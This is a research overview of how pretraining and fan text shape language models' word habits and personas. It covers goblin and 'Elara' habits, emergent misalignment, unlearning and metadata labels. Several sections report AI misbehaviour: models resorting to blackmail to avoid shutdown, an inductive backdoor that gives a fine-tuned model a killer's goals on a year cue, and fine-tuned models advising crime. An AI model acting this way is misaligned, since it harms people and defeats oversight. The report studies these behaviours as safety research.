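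OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. It had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so it also added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent. Willison (2026) quotes the instruction, which bans mentioning goblins and the other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request.

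OpenAI's account doesn't explain why the playful answers contained goblins in the first place, rather than some other creature. A reward can only strengthen something that a model already writes at least occasionally, and the model must have learned the word in pretraining. The account also leaves out how often goblins appeared under the Nerdy instructions before the reward had any effect. If they were already common, text by fantasy fans would be a plausible origin, though most of the increase would still be due to post-training.

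### Elara and other habits of AI fiction

Readers have noticed that chatbots reuse certain names in fiction, most famously "Elara" for the heroine of a fantasy or science fiction story. Elara is a figure in Greek mythology and a moon of Jupiter, and the name sounds like one that fantasy writers and role-players would invent. Amateur fantasy is therefore a reasonable guess as the source, but this resemblance alone is weak evidence.

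StoryScope, a study described in 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad*, measured other habits by comparing AI stories with human ones. The AI stories used dialogue for philosophical debate more often (59 percent, compared with 34 percent). They also described physical sensations more, such as a tightening chest and cold sweat where a person might write that a character "felt afraid". When AI stories referred to other works, 72 percent of the references were vague allusions, compared with 50 percent in the human stories.

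The body language may come from amateur novels. Roland and So looked for the passages that training on fiction had helped their model predict most. These often showed emotion through the face and body, as when a man in a romance clenches his jaw because he wants to argue. But people wrote those novels, and in StoryScope people used such descriptions less than AI did. Either the models had learned from a kind of fiction that uses them unusually often, or a later stage of training had made them more frequent.

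The vague allusions are harder to attribute to fanfiction, which often names characters and places from existing works. A model that imitated it closely would make more specific references than most writers do. Post-training could have removed the specific references, perhaps because developers wanted to avoid copyrighted characters, but then the vagueness would be another effect of post-training.

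A base model learns to use names about as often as its training text does in similar contexts. If chatbots use the name Elara far more often than human writers of the same kind of story, pretraining on human text can't fully explain it. One possible reason is how the software picks words. If Elara had a probability of only 2 percent but every other name had less, a program that always took the most likely name would choose Elara every time.

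Post-training could have a similar effect, as the goblins illustrate. Suppose that a base model names the heroine Elara in 2 percent of fantasy stories, and that each round of post-training triples the odds because stories with the name get slightly higher ratings or rewards. The odds start at 1 to 49. After four rounds they are 81 times higher, and the name appears in about 62 percent of stories. If the base model had used the name in only 0.2 percent of stories, it would appear in about 14 percent after the same four rounds. Post-training makes a rare name much more common in this example, but the final rate still depends heavily on how common the name was in the pretraining text.

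A model can also learn to reuse certain names from synthetic data, meaning training text that another model wrote. Training a new model on an older one's stories exposes it to the names in those stories, even if they are rare in the new model's pretraining corpus. This would explain why models from different companies often use the same name, though similar pretraining data would also explain it.

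AI stories also reach the web, where crawlers can collect them for later models. In its statement on data scraping, OTW said that AO3's rules didn't prohibit stories written wholly or partly with AI. A search of a recent crawl might therefore find many characters named Elara who appear on fan sites but were invented by chatbots. To learn whether fans were the original source, a researcher would have to search text from before about 2020, when few people had access to a model that could write a coherent story.

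The OLMo models would be good for testing these explanations because the data for every stage of their training is public. Researchers could count how often Elara appears in the pretraining text, and on which sites, then do a separate count for the post-training examples. They could then have the base model and the finished assistant each write a few thousand stories from the same openings. If the base model already overused the name, and most of the name's occurrences in the pretraining text came from fan sites, fan text would be the likely cause. If the name became common only in the assistant's stories, the next things to check would be the post-training examples and rewards.

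## Do fan and fictional texts shape the persona a model adopts?

Text about fictional characters can affect how a model behaves, but there is no good evidence that fan text about franchises has shaped any chatbot's default persona. Most controlled experiments vary text about AI systems instead. That text includes fiction, such as stories about murderous computers like HAL 9000, and discussion of AI risk on blogs and forums. The evidence about fan text comes mainly from checking which web pages activate particular parts of a model.

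### The persona selection hypothesis

A base model learns to continue text by and about many different characters. It can better predict what a villain, a patient teacher or a sarcastic forum regular will say next if it represents that character's traits. According to the persona selection hypothesis, post-training picks out one such character, the helpful assistant, and refines it.

Shanahan and colleagues (2023) gave an early version of this idea in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They describe a chatbot as playing a role. Many characters would fit the start of a conversation, and the model in effect keeps a distribution over them that narrows as the conversation goes on, unlike an actor who has studied one part in advance.

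Three Anthropic researchers, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, apply the idea to training. They treat each training example as evidence about the assistant's character, so that training on an answer shifts the model toward the kinds of character who would give it. This is the mixture formula from an earlier section, with characters in place of sources:

P(character | answer) ∝ P(answer | character) × P(character)

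Suppose a malicious character starts out 10,000 times less likely than a helpful one, but is 500 times more likely to give dangerous advice about car brakes. After one example of such advice, the odds of the malicious character are 1 to 20. After two, they are 25 to 1. If pretraining had made this character 100 times less likely, a third example would more than offset that. So whether a model has learned a type of character at all may matter more than how much text there is about it. Real training changes the odds in much smaller steps, though, and Marks and colleagues consider a strict version of this view somewhat too strong for the evidence.

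Some of their evidence comes from chatbots that sound like characters from training text. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors". When the researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a reference to its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, a stock example in writing about AI risk. It is hard to see how post-training could have encouraged that particular goal. But the researchers supplied the idea of a secret goal, so the output shows that the model had learned the stereotype, not that the model acts on it.

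*The Assistant Axis* (2026) offers other evidence, describing a direction in models' internal activity that separates the assistant from other characters. According to Marks and colleagues, models already have this direction before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful human characters. In one test, Llama 3.3 70B played a strategic planner and gave its name as Ethan Thompson. When the researchers pushed its activity away from the assistant, it called itself Ka'zion and wrote in a mystical style. The name sounds like one from fantasy fiction, but as with Elara, the resemblance is weak evidence of where the name came from.

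The opposing view is that post-training creates the assistant's persona largely anew. Reinforcement learning can produce skilled, goal-directed behaviour without any human text, as it did in programs that learned chess and Go from scratch. If developers use enough of it, the characters in the pretraining corpus may have little influence on the assistant's persona, though fan text could still affect what the model knows.

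Marks and colleagues reply that post-training consists mostly of conversations in which a helpful, knowledgeable person would do well, so adapting an existing character is easier for a model than learning a new way to behave. They admit the evidence is mixed. In one study, language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes in post-training, while in another, small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch. They also warn that the parts of a model that post-training reuses may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would lead researchers to overestimate how common reuse is.

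### What activates GPT-4o's "toxic persona"

Fine-tuning is further training on a small dataset. When fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave harmfully in unrelated areas, researchers call it emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance. When a user then asked for ways to make money quickly, the model suggested robbing a bank.

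To find the cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, each ideally responding to one recognisable thing. They picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad answers. They then strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o, a technique called steering, and kept the ten that caused the most misbehaviour.

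They named the most powerful one the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour of the fine-tuned models. Strengthening it also made the wrong advice in the fine-tuning data easier to predict. That would explain why training on such advice makes the feature more active, much as in the car brakes example.

Wang and colleagues describe the pretraining passages that most activate this feature as quotes from morally questionable characters. The three passages they print are about real people or politics, although the word "characters" suggests fiction. In one, two German servicemen joke about their attacks in the Second World War. Another is a mock-patriotic history of Texas that praises slavery, and the third is a newspaper report on an award for sexist remarks. All three come from WebText, which has many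 links to fan wikis, so passages from fan wikis had a fair chance of appearing. In chat data, the feature responds most to prompts that tell the model to play a character without rules.

Fan fiction appears in the descriptions of two other features among the ten, one for sarcasm in fiction and the other for conflict in stories about pop-culture franchises. These descriptions are weak evidence, because Wang and colleagues wrote them partly with a language model. The three web passages they print for the sarcasm feature are a conversation about a disability, a travel anecdote and a comic exchange of emails about unpaid design work, none of which is fan fiction. The franchise feature falls outside the top 1,000 when the researchers rank features by how much they respond to the fine-tuning data, while the toxic persona ranks 58th.

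In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters and ranked a million web pages from Dolma 3 by how strongly each page activated 23 features that could cause misbehaviour. The top pages were mostly blogs and opinion pieces on political or moral subjects, along with descriptions of fictional characters from fandom pages. Strengthening the feature with the clearest villain profile, found in Google's Gemma 3, made 62 percent of the model's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 percent after fine-tuning on bad advice.

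This is the most direct link between fan text and a persona, but it is only a correlation. Unlike influence functions, this method measures only how a finished model responds to a page. A page about a villain would activate a villain feature even if the model had learned about villains from newspapers. Dolma 3 is also a stand-in for the four models' training data, which their developers haven't released. Vetter and colleagues sampled equally from 24 topics, so their results don't indicate how much of the villain text on the web comes from fans.

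They then tested whether the pages could make a model misbehave. For three of the features, they selected up to 1,000 matching pages, wrote a suitable prompt for each and fine-tuned models to respond with a cleaned-up version of the page. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6 percent, in a run where about a third of the answers were incoherent. They also had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers based on the same pages. Fine-tuning Gemma 3 on these made 10.4 percent of its answers misaligned, with less than 10 percent incoherent. When the questions and answers were based on random pages, the misalignment rate was only 4.0 percent.

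The content of the pages therefore had an effect, but only after a language model had turned it into an assistant's answers. Wang and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers written by people barely activated the toxic persona. These findings make it unlikely that a finished assistant would turn malicious after training on a few pages about villains. They are weaker evidence about pretraining, when a model first learns the characters. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a character from pretraining to the assistant role, and that synthetic answers do this more efficiently than web pages.

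### The Terminator experiment

In the first *Terminator* film, a robot travels back to 1984 to kill a woman, and in the second, a robot of the same type protects her son. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on the protective Terminator's goals but not the killer's. When a prompt then stated that the year was 1984, the model adopted the killer's goals.

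Nothing in the fine-tuning data connected 1984 with killing, so the model must have learned the connection in pretraining. The fine-tuning pointed to a character, and the model's knowledge of the films supplied the rest. This is the clearest demonstration that knowledge of a franchise can determine a model's behaviour. The cue was also very slight, since a year by itself has little to do with robots.

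But the model could have learned the plot and the year from reviews, encyclopedia articles or television listings instead of fan texts. The researchers had also trained it toward the character, so it didn't adopt the role on its own. A minor character whom only a fan wiki describes would be a better test of fan text's influence. If fine-tuning a model on a few of that character's traits brought out others recorded on the wiki, the wiki would be the likely source.

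### Adding and removing text about AI

The best evidence that pretraining text affects an assistant's behaviour comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026). The researchers compared four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each trained on about 550 billion tokens of mostly web text. For one version, they removed text about AI, replacing 9.3 percent of the pretraining data. For two others, they added about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, or 1 percent of the total, in which AIs face high-stakes decisions. The AIs behave badly in the documents added for one version and well in those added for the other.

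Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 questions. In each, they told the model that it was an AI assistant, described a situation and offered a good and a bad action. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions but not those in the other 1,503.

| Training text | Bad actions chosen, situations covered by the documents | Bad actions chosen, other situations |
|---|---|---|
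| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good behaviour had a large effect, which extended to situations they didn't cover. The evidence that bad examples do harm is much weaker. The model trained on ordinary text chose the good action only slightly more often than the 50 percent expected from random answers, and the bad examples did little more than remove that small margin. They had no effect on the other questions.

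The benefit remained after the usual post-training on example conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the bad action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on bad examples also behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has learned to recognise it. However, adding the bad examples only near the end of base training left a lasting increase in misbehaviour. The researchers trained each version only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

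The experiment's documents imitated research papers and news articles as well as science fiction, and its questions came from blog posts, podcasts and textbook chapters on AI safety. This material is closest to online discussion of AI risk, so the experiment was not a test of fiction. The effect was also fairly narrow, as the model versions hardly differed on a test of general personality traits such as extraversion.

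Only the version without text about AI tests the effect of text written by people. Its blocklist covered hostile science fiction characters, so it probably removed some fan pages about them. But it also removed news, research and forum posts about AI, and the experiment can't separate the effect of removing those from the effect of removing fan pages.

Tice and colleagues tried fiction in a smaller experiment. They inserted friendly AI characters into 5,219 public-domain stories, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion, totalling 881 million tokens. They also generated 28,872 stories about a virtuous being identified only by a special symbol. Neither set worked nearly as well as the documents about high-stakes decisions. This may be because most of a novel is plot and scenery, and very little of it describes the AI's behaviour. The documents also resembled the test questions much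 more closely than the stories did.

When the researchers told the model to act as the virtuous being, it did better than the model trained on ordinary text. But its training data had no ordinary text about AI, and removing that text improves the results by itself. The comparison therefore does not clearly show that stories about a character mainly affect what a model does when it plays that character.

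### Stories about well-behaved AI

In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 and other companies' models sometimes resorted to blackmail in a fictional test. In the test, an AI that reads a company's email learns that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced this behaviour, partly with stories that a language model had written about AIs behaving admirably.

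The researchers first trained a base model on 14 million tokens of such stories and then on ordinary example conversations. It misbehaved significantly less often than a model trained without the stories, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Later, the researchers added about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, to a set of documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. Adding the stories reduced blackmail and similar misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. With a large set of both documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent.

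Here, 14 million tokens of stories helped, while 881 million tokens did little for Tice and colleagues. This may be because Anthropic's stories explained the AI's reasons and described its inner life. Anthropic's models were also presumably more capable. Density may also matter more than volume, as it does for vocabulary. A short story about how an AI makes a decision contains more about the AI's character than a novel in which an AI companion occasionally appears. Kutasov and colleagues say they are unsure which qualities of the stories matter, and the two groups used different tests, so these explanations are tentative.

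Kutasov and colleagues wrote that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction, but The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) presents science fiction as the established cause of the blackmail. The researchers didn't train a model without science fiction, and the success of good stories doesn't prove that bad stories caused the problem. Discussions of AI risk also describe machines that resist being shut down, so they could be another source of the behavior.

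### Playing a character by name

Fan text should matter most when a user asks for a character by name. Vetter and colleagues cite 2026 research in which models given only the name of a well-known character behaved in line with that character's personality, including with hostility when the character was a villain. They also cite work in which safety training made models worse at playing openly malevolent characters. Models have evidently learned a lot about famous characters, but these findings don't show how much text a model needs to play one faithfully.

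The available tests are not well suited to showing how a model's fidelity to a character changes with the amount of text about that character. *ArcANE* (2026), which tests whether a model portrays characters as they are at a given point in a story, includes a separate set of 253 questions about seven characters from two little-read Victorian novels, *He Knew He Was Right* and *The Odd Women*. This set is useful for comparing obscure characters with famous ones, but two novels are too few to show a trend. Their full text is also free online, so a model may know the books well even though hardly anyone writes about them.

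*Codifying Character Logic in Role-Playing* (2025) introduces a larger test, with 83 characters and 5,141 scenes, in which the model must predict what a character does next. The scenes and character profiles come from Fandom, so the model's answers are judged against fans' summaries. The model also receives the profile in the prompt, so a high score shows that it can follow a description but not that it learned the character in pretraining.

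To measure the effect of fan text, a researcher could withhold the profiles and compare scores with how often each character appears in an open corpus. Wikipedia popularity would be easier to use than corpus counts, but it wouldn't work for characters whom fans write about far more than the public reads about them, which are the most interesting cases here.

More fan text might even lower a model's score. A model that had learned about Sherlock Holmes mainly from stories in which he loves Watson could portray him consistently and still do badly on a test based on Conan Doyle's stories. The test would have to compare the model's Holmes with both Conan Doyle's version and the fans' version.

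### How far the evidence extends to fan text

The experiments on text about AI changed how a model behaves when a prompt calls it an AI. Most fan text is about wizards, detectives and soldiers, so one could argue that only the small part about robots and computers is relevant to an assistant's persona.

That is probably too strict. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which fine-tuning a model on archaic bird names led it to give the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late 19th century. The passages that activate the toxic persona are also mostly about people. A model can evidently carry traits from human characters into the assistant role if something in its later training points to them.

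The objection that fan text doesn't push in any one direction is harder to answer. Every document in Tice and colleagues' good set showed an AI making the right choice, whereas fan text has heroes and villains, and fanfiction often turns one into the other. More of it would give a model a wider range of characters to play without making any of them the default. Roland and So did find a general effect of fiction when they compared models trained with and without novels, but the effect was on style, so we can infer little from it about whether an assistant is honest or kind.

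There would be enough fan text to shape a model's persona if only the amount mattered. By the rough estimate in an earlier section, AO3's stories about Holmes and Watson as a couple are 40 to 60 times as long as the 14 million tokens of stories that helped at Anthropic. But the Anthropic stories were all about AI, and the model was trained on them after the rest of its base training. Tice and colleagues also found that documents had a larger effect on base models when they came late in training, whereas fan text is normally scattered throughout.

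Post-training may also erase whatever effect fan text has. Tice and colleagues used fairly light post-training without reinforcement learning, while commercial developers do much more. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of their constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning, but that test didn't isolate the effect of the stories.

Earlier training text can also affect what a model learns from post-training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained two copies of a model on documents that explained the same cheese preferences, for one copy as a liking for affordable things and for the other as a liking for American things. Both copies were then fine-tuned on the same examples, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the first favoured cheaper options in areas such as art and fashion, while the second took more pro-American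 positions on politics. Fan text could conceivably affect a model in this way, by changing which character a set of example answers seems to fit.

On tests like the blackmail scenario, Li and colleagues found that training on explanatory documents before fine-tuning cut misbehaviour from 68 to 5 percent in one model and from 54 to 7 percent in another, while fine-tuning alone reduced it much less. But when they gave the second model up to 80,000 fine-tuning examples with written-out reasoning, fine-tuning alone worked about as well. Earlier text may therefore have little effect after heavy post-training, at least in the situations that the post-training covers.

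Assistant training covers the ordinary assistant role most thoroughly. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests some of its good behaviour was tied to the name. If fan text affects personas, a user who asks for a scene with a starship's computer is more likely to notice the effect than one who asks for help with a spreadsheet.

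## What reduces the pull of fan text, and at what cost?

Developers can label each training document with its source, which weakens the pull of fan text without deleting it. Labels add very little to the work of training and help small models learn, but the tests didn't cover fan text. Removing the text makes a model worse at fiction and perhaps at everyday situations. Making a trained model unlearn a franchise suppresses the franchise's vocabulary more than its facts. Communities can block crawlers, but they can't withdraw the copies developers already have.

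### Telling the model where text comes from

In the mixture formula from an earlier section, a model has to infer the source of a prompt. Castillo and colleagues point out that this step is unnecessary if the model receives the source, s, as an input, because it then predicts from P(next | s, prompt) alone. If a label identifies the text as coming from a newspaper, the model only needs to have learned how newspapers use a word, even if a game's fans wrote most of the sentences containing it.

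A model has to learn what such labels mean, so developers add them in pretraining. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Tianyu Gao and colleagues put the name of the website, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90 percent of training. They left the name out of the loss, so the model learned to use it but not to predict it. They used plain text for the last 10 percent because a model trained only with labels averaged 50.3 on ten tests when the labels were missing, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training.

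A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with labels and then a plain final phase averaged 56.7 after 160 billion tokens of DCLM. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, so the labels reduced the data needed by a third. The researchers ran each experiment only once, but labels also helped at three other model sizes and on two other corpora.

A user can then steer the model by starting the prompt with a web address. On a test of common-sense knowledge, the 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 60.9 percent with the address of a trivia site, 54.7 percent with no address and 53.6 percent with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Wikipedia's address made toxic output several times less likely. By the same logic, a player could add a game wiki's address to get a word's meaning in the game, and anyone else could add a newspaper's address to get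 its ordinary meaning.

The website names themselves don't seem to matter for faster learning. When Tianyu Gao and colleagues replaced each name with a random string, the average score was still 56.7, so the labels apparently only have to show which documents belong together. Labelling only the most common websites helped less, which matters for hobby forums because many of them are small.

Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu. Full web addresses let a model match, after 60 billion tokens, what an ordinary model achieved after 100 billion, but labels from Wettig and colleagues' 24 topics and 24 formats made no noticeable difference to learning speed. Fan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which topic and format labels steered output better than website names did. A label such as "Games, Comment Section" might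 therefore be enough to reduce the pull of fan text, even if it doesn't speed up training.

### Labels and the competition for capacity

Labels can also limit how much one source crowds out the facts in another. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies. One eighth of the tokens described people who each appeared 100 times. The rest described people from a pool of 100 million, most of whom appeared at most once, so the model could learn almost nothing about them. This junk text reduced what the model stored about the first group by a factor of 20, compared with training on that group alone. When every biography in the first group began with a special token, the reduction was only a factor of two.

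The training data didn't explicitly say that the token marked useful text. The model presumably learned this because facts after the token kept recurring and other facts didn't. The token will probably help less with real text, because a fan wiki and a medical journal already differ in almost every sentence. The useful and junk biographies had the same form, so without the token the model had little basis for distinguishing them.

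When Allen-Zhu and Li made the junk repetitive by drawing its biographies from only 1,000 people, the model stored as much about the first group as it did without any junk. If this carries over to fan text, the many thousands of stories about Holmes and Watson take up little of the capacity that other facts need, while a wiki with a page for each of 100,000 minor objects would take up much more.

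A label might even help a model learn the wiki, since models trained with labels learn to prioritise sites full of facts. The model would then know more about *Star Wars* furniture but be less likely to mention it in text with a different label.

### The cost for short prompts

A model that is usually given a text's source gets less practice at inferring it. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) measured this in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, using strings of symbols from 32 artificial grammars. Each grammar was defined by five choices, each between two sets of rules, and a label could reveal some or all of those choices. Half of the training strings had no label.

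The researchers then gave each model the beginning of a string, without a label, and checked whether it could finish the string grammatically. Given the first five symbols, a model trained without labels succeeded 81 percent of the time. A model trained with labels that revealed three of the five choices succeeded 7 percent of the time, and one trained with labels that revealed all five choices never succeeded. Labels that revealed only one choice did not lower the success rate. Given the first 25 symbols, every model succeeded between 82 and 88 percent of the time.

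Something similar happens with real text. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that training with web addresses improved test results when the prompt included five worked examples, but not when it had none. Many questions to chatbots are short and unlabeled. Fan text has the most pull when a short question includes an ambiguous term, and a model trained with detailed labels might be worse at inferring the source in those cases.

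It is also unclear whether steering by web address would still work in a finished assistant, because Tianyu Gao and colleagues didn't study post-training. Castillo and colleagues keep labels out of the prompt by giving their 3-billion-parameter model a separate input for them. This input takes 844 possible descriptions of the coming text, and nothing in the prompt can overwrite it. The method requires a second network as deep and wide as the first, and training from scratch. If nobody sets the descriptions, the model predicts them from the text so far, so a prompt full of words from a game could still lead it to choose game descriptions.

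Labels can also help trace outputs to their sources. *DebugLM* (2026) describes training a model to output a tag naming the dataset behind a response when the user adds a special token to the prompt. A developer who gave fan wikis their own tag could check whether an odd answer gets that tag, though the tag would be the model's prediction, not a record of what caused the answer.

### What a model loses without the text

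Removing fan text also removes fiction and informal conversation from a corpus. Roland and So's model was clearly worse at predicting new novels when its training text included no novels. A developer who dropped the fiction archives should expect a similar loss.

Dialogue is already scarce in web data. *Data, Data Everywhere* (Parmar, Prabhumoye et al., 2024) classified the pages in more than 90 Common Crawl archives. Over 65 percent were homepages, news articles and blogs, and there was little conversational text. Most pages from online communities received a low quality rating, so quality filters may remove many of them anyway. Post-training adds other conversations, but these are mostly between a user and an assistant, so they are a poor guide to how hobbyists talk to each other.

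The effect on everyday knowledge is harder to measure. Wettig and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters on text selected in different ways and gave them nine tests. The table shows results for three: exam questions (MMLU), continuations of everyday situations (HellaSwag), and questions about how people behave and feel (Social IQa).

| Selection of text | Games and Entertainment, percent of tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag | Social IQa | Average of nine tests |
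|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pages | 11.1 | 30.3 | 57.5 | 49.9 | 51.6 |
| Topics rebalanced for MMLU and HellaSwag | 5.3 | 31.4 | 56.2 | 47.8 | 53.7 |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | 2.2 | 34.3 | 56.0 | 47.9 | 54.2 |
| DCLM classifier | 13.5 | 33.4 | 59.0 | 50.7 | 55.1 |

Models trained on the two selections that cut games and entertainment by half or more did slightly worse on HellaSwag and Social IQa than models trained on random pages, while the selection that kept them led to slightly better scores. This is weak evidence that such text teaches a model how people behave, because most of the differences are only one or two points, which could be noise, and the selections differ in many other ways.

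The mixtures that Wettig and colleagues predicted would be best for each test suggest a different explanation, that the useful hobby text was probably advice on how to do things rather than talk among fans. Both the HellaSwag and MMLU mixtures reduced Entertainment, Literature and Games. For HellaSwag, the share of Home and Hobbies nearly tripled and Science and Technology fell from 4.1 to 2.3 percent of the text, while for MMLU science rose to 26.3 percent. The HellaSwag mixture also raised tutorials from 3.6 to 20.2 percent, and many of that test's questions come from wikiHow, a site of household instructions.

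A developer could probably make up for much of the loss with other text. When the researchers rebalanced both topics and formats within the pages that the FineWeb-Edu classifier rated highly, the HellaSwag score rose from 56.0 to 62.5 and the MMLU score hardly changed. But these tests don't cover fiction or knowledge of games, so they wouldn't measure the losses that matter most to fans and to chatbot users who ask for fanfiction.

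Partial removal also has little effect on the words with the strongest pull, because hardly anyone but fans uses them. To weaken that pull, a model developer would have to remove nearly all of a game's fan text, and the model would then be unable to help players who use those words to mean the game.

### Unlearning Harry Potter

Retraining a large model without one source is expensive, so researchers have tried to remove a franchise from a finished model. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried this on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Meta had used 184,000 hours of processor time to pretrain the model, and the unlearning took about one hour.

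The obvious method, training on the books with the loss reversed, makes the model less likely to predict each word correctly, even though most words in a novel have nothing to do with its plot. When Harry introduces himself, reversing the loss on "Harry" would mostly damage the model's handling of "my name is". And if training did make "Ron" less likely as the name of Harry's best friend, the model would predict "Hermione" instead.

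Eldan and Russinovich instead trained the model towards what it might have predicted if it had never read the books. They estimated these predictions in two ways and combined them. For the first, they trained a copy of the model further on Harry Potter and looked at which words became more likely. They then lowered the scores of those words:

generic score = original score − α × max(0, score after extra training − original score)

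Here α is a positive constant that sets how strongly to push the scores down.

For the second, they had GPT-4 go through passages and list expressions specific to the books, each with a generic replacement. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" became "Skyball" and "Ron" became "Tom". The dictionary had about 1,500 entries. They ran the model on the text with these replacements and recorded its predictions, then trained it to make the same predictions for the original text. The aim was to break the link between Harry Potter and magic, not just to rename him.

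After 120 training steps, the probability of "magic" as the next word after "Harry Potter studies" had fallen from 22 percent to zero. Scores on seven general tests changed by at most 2.3 points. But the model made up details instead of indicating a gap in its knowledge. Its output described Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director, and his two best friends as a talking cat and a dragon.

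Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, that the unlearned model still had much of the knowledge. It scored 77 percent lower than the original model on "familiarity", Eldan and Russinovich's own measure, for which GPT-4 rates how much a continuation draws on the books. But it did slightly better than the original on short-answer trivia questions. For easy questions, the researchers could also read the right answer from its internal activity as accurately as from the original's. Further training on 8,000 sentences, about a tenth of the books' text, brought familiarity close to its original level.

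Lynch and colleagues suspect that the familiarity measure favours this method of unlearning. A continuation scores highly if it uses the books' special terms, which the method trains a model to avoid.

The evidence from other languages is mixed. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) gives examples of Russian questions that easily drew out facts about Harry Potter after unlearning. Lynch and colleagues translated their prompts into Russian and Spanish and found that the unlearned model still showed less familiarity with the books than the original model, although both did poorly. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025) reports that automatically generated prompts drew details such as Quaffles, the balls used in Quidditch, from unlearned models.

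These results mean that the method failed for a copyright holder, but it came close to what someone bothered only by stray fan references would want. Given a prompt about a burning forehead scar and a walk to the great hall, the model used to write "Hogwarts". After the method was applied, it wrote "the castle", even though it could still answer trivia questions.

The side effects are a more serious problem for that purpose. Lynch and colleagues found that the procedure also reduced the model's familiarity with English mythology and with how the Harry Potter films were made. Applying it to a franchise that borrows many ordinary words would probably cause more such damage, and someone would have to repeat it for every franchise.

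Instructing a model to hide what it knows takes less work than unlearning. Lynch and colleagues told the original Llama 2 to act as if it didn't know Harry Potter, which lowered its familiarity with the series, but less than unlearning did. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) includes some answers produced with this kind of guardrail. In one, the model writes that it has never heard of a magical time-travel device but calls the user Hermione, the name of a character in the series.

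### Asking which sense the user means

Context can change a model's answer without retraining, but small models use it poorly. *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) uses 1,700 ambiguous questions whose answers depend on the country, much as "this weekend's football" means different sports in New York and London. The researchers asked each question for two countries and checked whether the model's preference moved towards the right answer both times.

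When the prompt named the country, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on unlabelled news switched correctly for 21.4 percent of the questions, and a 1-billion-parameter model for 6.0 percent. Training with labels for the website, country and continent raised these figures to 24.1 and 7.8 percent, so model size mattered far more than labels. The much larger models in Hu and colleagues' test of similar scientists made almost no mistakes once the prompt included a profile of each scientist. A current chatbot would therefore probably switch to the ordinary sense of a word if the user asked.

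Users often don't know that a word has a second sense, so the chatbot may have to ask which one they mean. They then have to send an extra message, which is annoying if the meaning was obvious. The difficulty is deciding when to ask. Asking makes sense when the model gives two senses about equal probability. But if it gives the game's sense 99.9 percent, the probabilities provide no reason to ask, even if most users have never played the game, because they reflect who wrote the training text rather than who is asking. Developers could correct for this by checking what users turn out to mean by such words.

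### Blocks, leaks and licences

Fan communities can act without waiting for developers, but they mostly control new text. AO3 blocks Common Crawl, limits how quickly visitors can request pages, and offers no official interface for bulk downloads. Johnson and colleagues warn that these measures don't guarantee that newer stories stay out of training data. In spring 2025, a user uploaded a dataset of about 12.6 million AO3 works to Hugging Face. The site took it down after a copyright complaint from OTW, but a takedown doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

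Google and OpenAI licensed Reddit's content in 2024, and in 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic and the search company Perplexity for allegedly using posts without permission. Licences don't reduce the amount of forum text in training data, and may increase it by giving the buyer a complete and current supply. They also give the hobbyists who wrote the posts little say. Johnson and colleagues asked every author in their dataset of fan stories for consent and let them withdraw it later, but no one could do that for millions of anonymous accounts.

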